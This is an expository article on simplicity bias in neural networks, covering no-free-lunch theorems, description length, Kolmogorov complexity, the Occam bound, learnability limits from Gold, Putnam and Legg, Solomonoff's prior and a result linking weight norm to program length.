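# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the patterns they cannot learn

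## Simplicity, description length and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, engineers give it examples with known answers and use an algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, to repeatedly adjust the weights so that the errors shrink. The aim is generalisation, which means correct answers on cases outside the training set. Modern networks generalise even when they have many more weights than training examples, although statisticians had good reasons to expect that they wouldn't. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a trained network to compute a simple rule out of all the rules that fit the examples. "Simple" usually means that the rule has a short description. A network with this bias will do badly on some patterns, and some writers on AI safety use the same bias to infer which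 goals a trained system is likely to have.

### Networks that memorise and still generalise

Classical statistical learning theory ties generalisation to the capacity of a class of rules, which is roughly its ability to fit any set of labels. If a class has low capacity and one of its rules fits the training data well, that rule will probably do about as well on new data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that theorems of this kind justify a preference for simple classes but offer no guarantee for classes as rich as those used in deep learning.

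Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how rich those classes are. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and trucks, and gave every training image a random label, so that the images no longer predicted the labels. Then they trained standard image networks on them. An Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about what random guessing gives. Trained on the true labels, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. Neither run used explicit regularisation, the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions. Adding two such techniques raised test accuracy on the true labels to 89.05%, so they help a little but cannot be the main reason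 the network generalises.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorise any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network. An account of generalisation that considers only which rules a network can represent, or how well it fits its training set, therefore predicts the same result for both runs and is wrong about one of them.

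### Why fitting the data never singles out a rule

Any finite set of observations is compatible with many rules. For example, there are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. If a training set covers 50,000 of them, a rule may answer yes or no on each of the other 998,576. So 2 to the power of 998,576 rules agree with every training example but differ on the remaining inputs. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves the corresponding result for sequences. For any string of observations and any describable continuation, some hypothesis fits the observations and predicts that continuation.

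No-free-lunch theorems turn this into a limit on all learning algorithms. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) review the two best-known versions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*. Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged with equal weight over all yes-or-no classification problems. This follows from the count above, because exactly half of the rules that agree with the training set give yes on any new input, so no guess is better than any other. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove, without averaging, that for every learner there is some task on which it probably does poorly while another learner succeeds perfectly. A learner can therefore generalise on real tasks only if its way of choosing among the rules that fit the training set matches those tasks.

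A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, separates hard restrictions, which remove rules from consideration, from soft biases, which keep every rule available and rank them. His running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line; if they follow a more complicated pattern, the curve uses higher powers as needed. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards rules that are simple by some stated measure. The measure must be stated because smoothness, small weights and short programs can rank the same rules in different orders.

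### Description length is a prior in disguise

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses three sequences of 10,000 bits to illustrate that any regularity allows a shorter description. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program with a loop can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program for it contains the whole sequence written out. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other regularity, and a code that exploits the imbalance can shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits.

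The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed code. The codes used here are prefix codes, in which no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a word ends. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of four items with the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111. If someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and writes 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the sequence begins with a particular word of L bits with probability 2 to the power of −L. It cannot begin with two different words of a prefix code, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. (For the four words above, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.) This is Kraft's inequality, and it turns every prefix code into a probability distribution. Conversely, for any distribution P over rules, there is a prefix code in which each rule has length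 −log₂ P, rounded up to a whole number of bits. A rule with probability 1/1,024 gets 10 bits.

A preference for short descriptions is therefore the same thing as a prior probability, a weighting of the rules before any data arrive. This is useful for neural networks because drawing a network's weights at random gives each function some probability of being the one the network computes. These probabilities are the network's prior over functions, and taking −log₂ of each one gives a description length for that function.

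Every prior has a matching code, so every network favours rules that are "simple" in the code derived from its own prior. The claim that networks favour simple rules is therefore informative only when simplicity is measured by a code that does not come from that prior.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

The obvious independent source is a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program given enough time and memory. For a rule f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and Solomonoff used it to define a universal prior, which weights each program of length n by 2^(−n). Kolmogorov complexity depends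 only on the length of the program, not on how long it runs or how much output it produces. The first billion digits of π therefore have very low complexity, because a short program can generate them.

Different languages assign different lengths, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

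The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program that does the same thing, so the shortest A program for x is longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter. Exchanging the languages gives the bound in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it depends on A and B but not on x.

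The fixed constant in the invariance theorem is negligible for long enough objects, but for a single rule of moderate length it may be larger than the description length it is supposed to correct. Grünwald warns that the theorem has little to offer when samples are small. Muhlstein proves that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, one can choose a universal language that ranks the hypotheses in any desired order. Such a language may be very contrived, and whether any language is objectively better than another remains in dispute.

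Another drawback of K is that no program can compute it for every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds are easy to get, since the length of any program that prints x is one. In practice, researchers estimate complexity with bounds of this kind, such as the size of a compressed file.

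Most objects have no short description because there are too few short programs to describe them all. According to Goldblum and colleagues, a random string of n bits has complexity n − k or less with probability at most 2^(1 − k), so the chance of saving even 20 bits is at most 1 in 524,288. Wolpert's theorem weights all problems equally, and almost all of them are patternless in this way. Real datasets look different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained image networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10, given the images, far enough to rule out with great confidence that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

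### The Occam bound

Does a short rule that fits the data also predict well? There is a theorem on this, often called the Occam bound. Fix a prefix code for rules before looking at any data. Draw n training examples independently from some distribution, and let the error of a rule be the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a fresh example from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − d over the draw of the examples, every rule that fits all n of them satisfies

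error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n,

where L is the description length of that rule in bits.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the standard proof. A rule with error p agrees with n independent examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. A rule misleads if it fits every example although its error is above the limit in the formula. Substituting that limit for p shows that a given rule misleads with probability at most d · 2⁻ᴸ. The probability that at least one rule misleads is at most the sum of these probabilities, even if there are infinitely many rules, and by Kraft's inequality that sum is at most d.

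The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats d as the total allowed probability of failure and divides it unevenly among the rules. A rule's share shrinks almost to zero as the rule gets longer, and a smaller share means a looser limit. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that long descriptions allow so many candidate rules that some will match the sample by luck.

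With n = 50,000 and d = 0.05, ln(1/d) is about 3. For a rule of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, L ln 2 is about 693, so the bound on the error is 696/50,000, or about 1.4%. For a table that stores 50,000 memorised yes-or-no labels at one bit each, the bound is about 69%. Tossing a coin gives an error of 50%, so the bound for the table is uninformative. At this sample size, the bound drops below 50% only for rules shorter than about 36,000 bits. The weights of the Inception network, at 32 bits each, take up some 53 million bits, for which the formula gives a bound above 700, although no error can exceed 1. A useful bound for a real network requires a description of what it computes that is far shorter than the list of its weights.

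Having more rules to choose from, on the other hand, raises the error bound very little. Yang and colleagues point out that a class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to a rule's description, which for 50,000 examples raises the bound by less than 0.03 of a percentage point. A network that can memorise anything can therefore still generalise, provided that the rule it learns is short. A weaker version of the bound, which Wilson states for any prior, applies to rules that make some mistakes in training. It adds the square root of (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n) to the training error, which is about 8.3 percentage points for the 1,000-bit rule.

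Wilson concludes from bounds of this kind that generalisation in deep learning was never mysterious. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. The proof above supports their objection. It assumes only that the code's probabilities add up to at most 1, so it would hold equally well for a code that assigned its shortest words to a few thousand arbitrary rules. The code must be chosen before seeing the data, because a code written afterwards could assign the memorised table a single bit. The choice of language also matters at realistic sample sizes. If switching languages lengthens a rule by 10,000 bits, its bound at n = 50,000 rises by about 14 percentage points.

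The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the training distribution. Yang and colleagues note that two rules can both fit the training examples and have the same bound, yet disagree on kinds of inputs that were not in training, such as longer ones.

### Computing a rule, favouring it and finding it

The Occam bound applies to a short rule once a learner has found it. Whether a network learns a particular rule depends on whether some setting of its weights computes the rule, whether its prior over functions favours the rule, and whether training finds the rule from random starting weights.

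A rule's description length does not by itself determine whether a network can compute it or whether training will find it. A rule may have a very short program yet require more steps of computation than a network of fixed depth can carry out. In the experiment with random labels, gradient descent found a memorised table, even though there are so many such tables that no prior can give most of them more than a tiny probability. It still reached the table because random labels almost never have a much shorter rule.

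In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that a transformer encoder with enough layers and a long enough input window can emulate any program within given limits of time and memory. They also designed a training objective that penalises both errors and the description length of the weights. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a highly compressible, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find solutions of that kind. Shaw and colleagues deliberately wrote this prior towards short descriptions into the objective, so it differs from the prior that a network has because of its architecture and randomly drawn weights.

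## Proofs about ideal learners: what enumeration can and cannot reach

In Shaw and colleagues' work, compact solutions existed but standard optimisers failed to find them. A learner with unlimited time and memory could find them by trying every candidate rule in turn. Mathematicians have studied such ideal learners since the 1960s. Their theorems concern computable patterns, which are sequences or functions that some program produces. Even with unlimited resources, a learner that is itself a program must miss some of these patterns.

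### Learning by enumeration

E. Mark Gold introduced the standard model, identification in the limit, in the 1960s. A learner receives the values of an unknown function one at a time, and after each value it names a program as its current hypothesis. It succeeds if it eventually names a correct program and never changes it again. In their survey *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out that in general no procedure can decide whether the learner has already settled on its final hypothesis.

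Gold's method is learning by enumeration. The learner has a fixed list of candidate rules, and after each new value it adopts the first rule on the list that fits all the values so far. Suppose the list contains every sequence that repeats a block of bits forever, with shorter blocks first: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. The true sequence is 011011011... The learner starts with the block 0 and correctly predicts 0. It predicts 0 again, but the next bit is 1. The first block that fits 01 is 01 itself, the fourth on the list, so the learner predicts 0. The next bit is again 1. The first block that fits 011 is 011 itself, the tenth on the list. The learner has made two mistakes by this point, and it keeps this block forever.

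The method works because a wrong rule is permanently ruled out at the first place where it differs from the true one. Only finitely many wrong rules come before the true one on the list, and the true one never fails. The argument requires that one program can produce the whole list and that every rule on it is total, which means that it gives a value for every input after a finite computation. A learner could wait forever while checking a rule that is not total. *Learning Recursive Functions* gives the primitive recursive functions as an example of a class that meets both conditions. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start.

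If the list runs from short descriptions to long ones, learning by enumeration is a very pure simplicity bias, since the learner always holds the shortest rule that fits. The learner would eventually succeed with the list in any order, but the order affects how many mistakes it makes first. If the correct rule is in position one million, the learner may make almost a million mistakes, one for each rule ahead of it.

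### Twenty bits, twenty mistakes

Barzdins and Freivalds found a much faster method for yes-or-no functions, now known as the halving algorithm. It divides the list of rules into groups of rapidly growing size and predicts whatever most of the rules in the current group that fit the data so far predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. In the version that Zeugmann and Zilles present, the learner makes at most 4 log₂ n mistakes when the correct rule is in position n, which is fewer than 80 for position one million.

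The same idea works with weights. Give each deterministic rule a positive weight so that all the weights add up to at most 1. At each step, predict the bit with the greater total weight among the rules that still fit. If the prediction is wrong, the rules that predicted it had at least half of the remaining weight, and they all drop out. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−m). The true rule never drops out, so if its weight is 2^(−20), the remaining weight can never fall below that, and m is at most 20.

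Under a prefix code, a rule with an L-bit description has weight 2^(−L), and if that rule is true, the learner makes at most L mistakes, however long the sequence is. Unlike the Occam bound, this bound doesn't require independent examples, only that the true rule has some weight. The weights must add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,048,576 rules can have a weight of 2^(−20) or above, and a learner can learn some patterns quickly only by learning almost all others more slowly.

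A similar bound holds for rules that give probabilities. A mixture combines probabilistic rules μ₁, μ₂, ... with weights w₁, w₂, ... and assigns to a string x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + ...

To predict the next bit, it divides the probability of the extended string by the probability of the string so far. The usual measure of error is the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits. Adding up the losses over a whole string gives −log₂ of the probability of that string. Since every term in the sum is at least zero, ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for each rule i. Taking logarithms gives

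total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of rule i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

Sterkenburg (2026) states this bound in *Solomonoff Induction* for every rule in the mixture and every finite string. A rule with weight 2^(−20) can therefore beat the mixture by at most 20 bits in total, an average of 0.00002 bits per prediction over a million predictions. If the rule is deterministic and correct, its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits. The mixture can then give the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, which is the same mistake bound as before.

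### Putnam's diagonal argument

These guarantees cover only the rules in the list or mixture. In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. He argued that an inductive method should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both demands.

Sterkenburg gives a short form of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and writing down the less likely bit, or 1 if both are equally likely. A program can do this because the predictor is computable, so the sequence is a computable pattern. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its loss grows by at least one bit at every step, while a rule that computes the sequence has no loss.

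For the learner with the list of repeating blocks, the construction begins as follows.

| Bits so far | First block that fits | Predicted next bit | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is a single 1 followed by zeros forever. A repeating block that starts with 1 must eventually produce another 1, so every block the learner tries fails, and it moves to longer and longer ones. The same learner would learn a repeating block of a million random bits.

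Another toy predictor is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 if k of the first n bits were 1. For this predictor, the construction produces the sequence 101010..., and the first six predicted probabilities of a 1 are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7. The predictor never detects the alternation because it only counts ones.

Both failures are easy to repair. For example, the block learner will learn the sequence 1000... if it is added to the list. But the repaired learner is another computable predictor, so the construction produces a new sequence that it fails to learn. Automating the repairs doesn't help, since a predictor together with a program that keeps repairing it is still a computable predictor.

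### The missed pattern has a short program

A learner that favours simple rules might be expected to miss only complicated patterns. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that this is wrong when Kolmogorov complexity is the measure. A program for the missed sequence needs a copy of the predictor and a short loop: run the predictor on the bits so far, print the opposite of its prediction, add that bit to the record and repeat. If p is the predictor and ω is the sequence it misses, then

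K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the length of the loop and does not depend on p. Randomising the predictions doesn't avoid the problem, according to Legg, because the loop can estimate the predictor's probabilities by simulation and print the less likely bit.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence it fails to learn would have complexity below n, so it would have to learn that sequence too. Legg also proved that predictors of roughly this size exist. His construction stores a number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce an endless sequence. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough output, then follows the first one that agrees with the data. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, which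 is roughly 1,021 bits for n = 1,000.

No general method can find h, because it would have to decide which programs run forever. Very powerful predictors exist, but Legg proved that every consistent formal system has a limit on n beyond which it cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

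Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to what is hard to learn in the other direction, because a short program can learn complex sequences. The block learner, for example, learns repeating blocks of any complexity. Running time is a better guide. Legg describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program prints within 2^n steps, for all sufficiently large n. Given n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the data. This works because the search eventually includes the right program, and every earlier program that disagrees with the sequence is eventually ruled out.

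A sequence that no short predictor can learn must therefore take an extremely large number of steps to compute. At the hundredth bit, the limit of 2^n steps is already about 10^30. The predictor that learns everything below this limit is no more practical, since by that bit it may run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. The sequence that this predictor misses has a short program, but that program must exceed 2^n steps infinitely often, because otherwise the predictor would learn the sequence.

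Generating the sequence that a predictor misses takes about as much computation as running the predictor, since each bit requires running it once. For a weak predictor this can be very little, as the sequences 1000... and 101010... show. A stronger predictor misses patterns that are still simple by Kolmogorov's measure but take more computation to generate.

### The exact reach of enumeration

Barzdins proved that learning by enumeration and next-value prediction can learn exactly the same classes of functions. A next-value predictor is a program that accepts any finite run of values and predicts the next one. It learns a function if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. If its last mistake is at position m, a program can reproduce the whole function by storing the values up to m and using the predictor for the rest. A single program can therefore list every finite string of values,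 each continued by the predictor's predictions. Every rule on this list is total, and the list includes every function the predictor learns, so learning by enumeration over the list learns all of those functions too.

Conversely, one can turn enumeration into next-value prediction by predicting with the first rule on the list that fits the values so far. The search always ends if the list also includes every finite string followed by zeros.

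A theorem by Barzdins and Freivalds, which Zeugmann and Zilles also prove, describes the same boundary in terms of time. A class of functions fits on a list of total rules if and only if one computable time limit t works for the whole class, however long the functions' descriptions are. The limit works if each function in the class has a program that computes its nth value within t(n) steps, with at most finitely many exceptions. To get a time limit from a list, let t(n) be the longest time that any of the first n rules needs on input n. Rule 50 then stays within the limit from n = 50 onwards. To get a list from a time limit, run every program but replace its output with 0 whenever it runs over, and include versions that allow extra time on finitely many inputs. The resulting rules are all total, and the list contains the whole class.

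Gold conjectured that enumeration was the only method of identification, according to the textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration*. The self-describing functions are a counterexample. A function is self-describing if its first value is the number of a program that computes it. A learner can identify any such function by reading the first value and naming that program, without searching. However, no computable list of total functions contains all the self-describing ones. For any computable function g, a standard theorem on self-reference gives a program numbered i that outputs i, g(0), g(1) and so on. Deleting the first value of every function on such a list would therefore produce a computable list of all total computable functions. That list cannot exist, because adding 1 to the nth value of the nth function gives a total computable function that is not on it.

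By Barzdins's theorem, no next-value predictor can learn all the self-describing functions, which are functions whose first value names a program that computes them. Running that program would predict these functions correctly. But on other data, the first value may name a program that never halts, so this method doesn't always produce a prediction, as a next-value predictor must.

In 1975 Blum and Blum studied a milder extension, in which the learner can use rules that are undefined on some inputs, provided it can always check whether a rule gives a particular value on a particular input. Running times satisfy this condition, because you can check whether a program halts after exactly 500 steps by running it for 500 steps. The running-time functions of all programs that always halt are therefore learnable by enumeration in this wider sense, although no list of total rules contains them all.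 The extension adds nothing for yes-or-no functions.

Two classes that fit on lists are always learnable together, since a learner can merge the lists. This can fail when a class does not fit on a list. Barzdins proved that no learner can identify both the self-describing functions and the functions that are zero from some point on, although each class is easy by itself. For any given learner, he builds a function whose first value is the number of its own program. He adds zeros until the learner's current hypothesis yields a next value, writes a different value there, and repeats. If the zeros never stop, the function is zero from some point on, and every later hypothesis fails to give its next value. If the zeros stop each time, the function is self-describing and the learner's hypothesis is wrong infinitely often. So no learner can identify every computable function.

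### Languages learned from positive examples

Gold's best-known negative result concerns a learner that receives only positive examples. A language here is a set of strings, and the learner must identify it from a sequence in which every string in the language eventually appears and no other string does. Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) calls such collections super-finite and observes that the result establishes a separation between learning from positive examples alone and learning from both positive and negative examples. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) notes that one of Gold's motives was to formalise how children acquire language.

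The proof uses an opponent who chooses which string the learner sees next. The opponent repeats one string from the infinite language until the learner guesses the set containing only that string. A learner that can identify every finite language must eventually make this guess. The opponent then adds a second string and waits until the learner guesses that pair, and keeps adding strings in this way so that every string in the infinite language eventually appears. The learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on the infinite language.

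A preference for short descriptions can make learning from positive examples even harder. The rule "any string of a's" is shorter than "any string of at most 1,000 a's", so a learner that prefers short rules tries it first. If the narrower rule is true, every positive example also fits the broader one, and the learner never gives it up. Putting narrow rules first doesn't solve the problem, because an infinite language would have to come after infinitely many finite ones.

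Dana Angluin later found the exact condition for success. Each language in the collection must contain a finite set of strings such that no other language in the collection contains them all and is a proper subset of the first. Even the collection of regular languages, which machines with a finite number of states can recognise, fails this condition. By contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that, for every countable collection, a learner can eventually generate new, valid strings from the target language without having to identify it.

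Many cognitive scientists have taken Gold's theorem to support the view that part of language is innate, though Johnson (2004) reports disagreement about what it shows. The theorem allows an opponent to present the strings in any order and with any frequency. If the strings instead come from a probability distribution, the absence of a string becomes evidence. Suppose one rule gives two words a probability of 1/2 each, and another gives those two and two others 1/4 each. After ten words that all fit the narrower rule, that rule has assigned the data a probability 1,024 times as high as the broader one has. A mixture that includes both rules therefore shifts its weight toward the narrower one without needing negative examples.

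### The universal prior

Putnam's theorem does not rule out an incomputable learner that covers every computable pattern. Solomonoff defined one in 1964, using his universal prior, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. This learner uses the list of all programs, including those that stop producing output.

The universal prior M, in Levin's form, is defined using a universal machine that reads its input one bit at a time and never erases its output. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x when its input bits come from fair coin tosses. It equals the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every input p that makes the machine print x and has no shorter beginning that does so. Sterkenburg calls the resulting predictors Solomonoff-Levin predictors. If a program of L bits produces an infinite sequence, M gives every beginning of that sequence a probability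 of at least 2^(−L), so its total log loss on the sequence is at most L bits.

Some programs stall after printing x, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), which makes M a semi-measure. M is also a weighted mixture of all semi-measures that a program can approximate from below, and it belongs to this class itself. The class of computable predictors has no such universal member, because Putnam's construction would defeat any candidate.

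To approximate M(x), one runs every possible input for more and more steps and adds the weight of each one that produces x. The total only rises, but no program can determine in general how far it is below M(x), because an input that has produced nothing after a billion steps may still produce x. A prediction is harder to approximate because it divides one such total by another, so the estimate can rise or fall. It converges to the right value, but there is no computable guarantee of how close it is at a given time.

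Sterkenburg gives a proof that no program can approximate these predictions even from below. If one could, another program could use the approximation to build a sequence that M fails to learn. It would print ones until the approximation showed that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, which must eventually happen because M learns the sequence of all ones. It would then print a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give every 0 in it a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence. Putnam's argument therefore fails for M only because no program can calculate M's predictions well enough to carry out the construction.

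Anyone using M in practice would have to stop the approximation at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. Each universal machine also has its own M, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### Learners with a time limit

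One way to get a computable learner is to penalise running time as well as length. Levin's universal search does this for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives each L-bit program about 2^(−L) of the total time. If a 20-bit program finds the solution in 1,000 steps, the search finishes after about a billion steps. In effect, the search ranks programs by length plus the logarithm of running time. A 10-bit program that needs 2^40 steps therefore comes much later than a 20-bit program that needs 2^10.

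Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar idea to prediction. In a simple variant, a program of L bits that takes t steps to print a string contributes 2^(−L)/t to the probability of that string. Programs that need more than T steps contribute at most 1/T in total, so ignoring them causes an error of at most 1/T. The prior is therefore computable, but its guarantee is weaker. The total loss on a pattern is now at most L + log₂ t bits, where t is the time needed to print the string so far.

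For a 100-bit program that prints n bits in n² steps, the bound after a million bits is about 140 bits, which is still excellent. If the program needs 2^n steps, the bound is 1,000,100 bits, which is no longer a useful guarantee because coin tossing would lose exactly a million. A time-bounded learner misses patterns that have short programs but long running times, and Putnam's construction produces such a pattern for every time-bounded learner.

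### A trained network is a computable predictor

A network that predicts the next symbol of a sequence carries out a fixed calculation with finitely many weights of finite precision, so it is a computable predictor. For any such predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Further training can't remove this limitation, because a network that keeps adjusting its weights as the sequence arrives is also a computable predictor, if the training algorithm and its random seed count as part of the program.

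For a network that receives only the last w bits, the missed sequence is eventually periodic. Each new bit depends only on the previous w bits, so the sequence repeats once any block of w bits recurs. With w = 20, the repeating part is at most 1,048,576 bits long. A learner with a longer window could easily learn this pattern, and generating it takes at most one run of the network per bit.

Whether the missed sequence counts as simple depends on the size of the network. A billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits, so a program for the sequence that contains those weights is at least that long. The program might be shorter if it included the training code and data instead, but for a large network these are also long. Legg's theorem shows only that the sequence is not much more complex than the network, and the network can be far more complex than rules that people would call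 simple.

The proof also applies to every computable predictor, whatever its inductive bias. A network that preferred complicated rules would also have a sequence it could not learn, so the theorem is not evidence that simplicity bias caused a particular failure. Sterkenburg concludes that the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems still holds for every real learning method, including neural networks.

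Putnam's proof does not show that missed patterns occur in nature. It constructs a sequence for one particular predictor, and the obvious way to generate that sequence is to run a copy of the predictor and reverse its predictions. Someone with access to a network's weights could do this deliberately. Weather records, photographs and ordinary text come from processes that contain no copy of the network, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to follow such a sequence. They might still contain other patterns that the network misses, but the proof does not identify those patterns or show how common they are.

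## Proofs that tie a network's weights to the length of a program

Distinguishing the patterns that neural networks learn easily from the ones they miss requires a link between a network's weights and the length of a description of what the network computes. A theorem about all computable predictors cannot provide that link. Several recent papers prove such links, using different measures of length for different kinds of network. Most of these results concern the best possible weights, which training may never find.

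One possible link between networks and program length is the size of the weights. Engineers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step and often improves generalisation. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) offers the explanation that, in one kind of transformer, the smallest weights that compute a function correspond to the shortest program for it.

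### Small weights and short programs

An ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Musat's looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly until a halting signal appears, adding one blank position to its working memory each round. With unlimited rounds and memory, it can compute anything a program can. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and stays below a fixed maximum, so each weight's value can hold only a few bits.

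The weight norm here is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, each raised to a power p of at least 1. With p = 2, it is the sum of squares that weight decay traditionally penalises. Dividing by δ^p expresses the norm in units of the smallest possible non-zero weight, so N weights of size δ have a norm of exactly N. Musat proves that, for every computable function f that gives an output for every input,

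smallest norm that computes f ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The minimum covers networks of every size.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. The program contains a fixed simulator for looped transformers and a list of the network's N non-zero weights. Deleting every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero leaves at most about N neurons. Each weight's column in its matrix identifies one of these neurons, so listing the column takes about log₂ N bits. The row and value take only a few more bits per weight. The program's length is therefore about N log₂ N plus a multiple of N, so a function that a small-norm network can compute must have a fairly short program.

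The other half stores an arbitrary program in as few weights as possible. Storing the bits in the values of the weights would take roughly as many weights as there are bits, so Musat stores them in the positions of the non-zero weights. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, exactly 1,000 non-zero weights can be placed in about 2^11,400 ways, so choosing one arrangement stores about 11,400 bits, or more than 11 bits per non-zero weight. The zeros add nothing to the norm. Longer programs need a larger grid, and the number of bits per non-zero weight grows like the logarithm of the program's length.

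To read the grid, the network keeps one marker for the current row and another for the current column. In each round, the column marker selects a column, and a threshold suppresses every entry except the one in the marked row. The column marker then advances by one, and the row marker advances at the end of each row. Reading the grid takes about 11 non-zero weights per row, a negligible share for long programs. Once the program is in working memory, a fixed set of further weights acts as a universal machine and runs it. Two attention heads retrieve the contents of the neighbouring memory cells, a third sends the machine's current state to every position, and each round carries out one step.

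For a program of a million bits that has no shorter equivalent, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, each encoding roughly 20 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 19.9. This count includes only the leading term. Corrections that vanish in the limit are still large at this length, so Musat's recipe for the grid gives about 2,500 rows and 375,000 non-zero entries. The universal machine also adds a fixed amount. For rules of a few hundred bits, that amount could exceed everything else, so the theorem does not determine which of two short rules has the smaller norm.

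### What a small norm guarantees

A network with a small norm has a short description, so the Occam bound applies to it. Suppose a looped transformer has N non-zero weights of the smallest size, fits all n training examples and halts on every input. Musat's version of the bound limits its error to about

(N log₂ N + cN + ln(1/d)) / n,

where c is a constant and d is the allowed probability of failure. For 50,000 weights, N log₂ N is about 780,000, which contributes 7.8 percentage points if there are ten million training examples. The total number of weights, zeros included, does not appear in the formula.

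Musat also analyses the usual training objective with weight decay, which adds the norm times a coefficient to the training loss. With the right coefficient, the function that minimises this sum compresses the data about as well as the best choice under the universal prior, in the limit of complex tasks. This coefficient is proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortest total description of the data. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but an estimate is good enough. If the true length is a million bits and the estimate is two million, the coefficient is only 5% too high.

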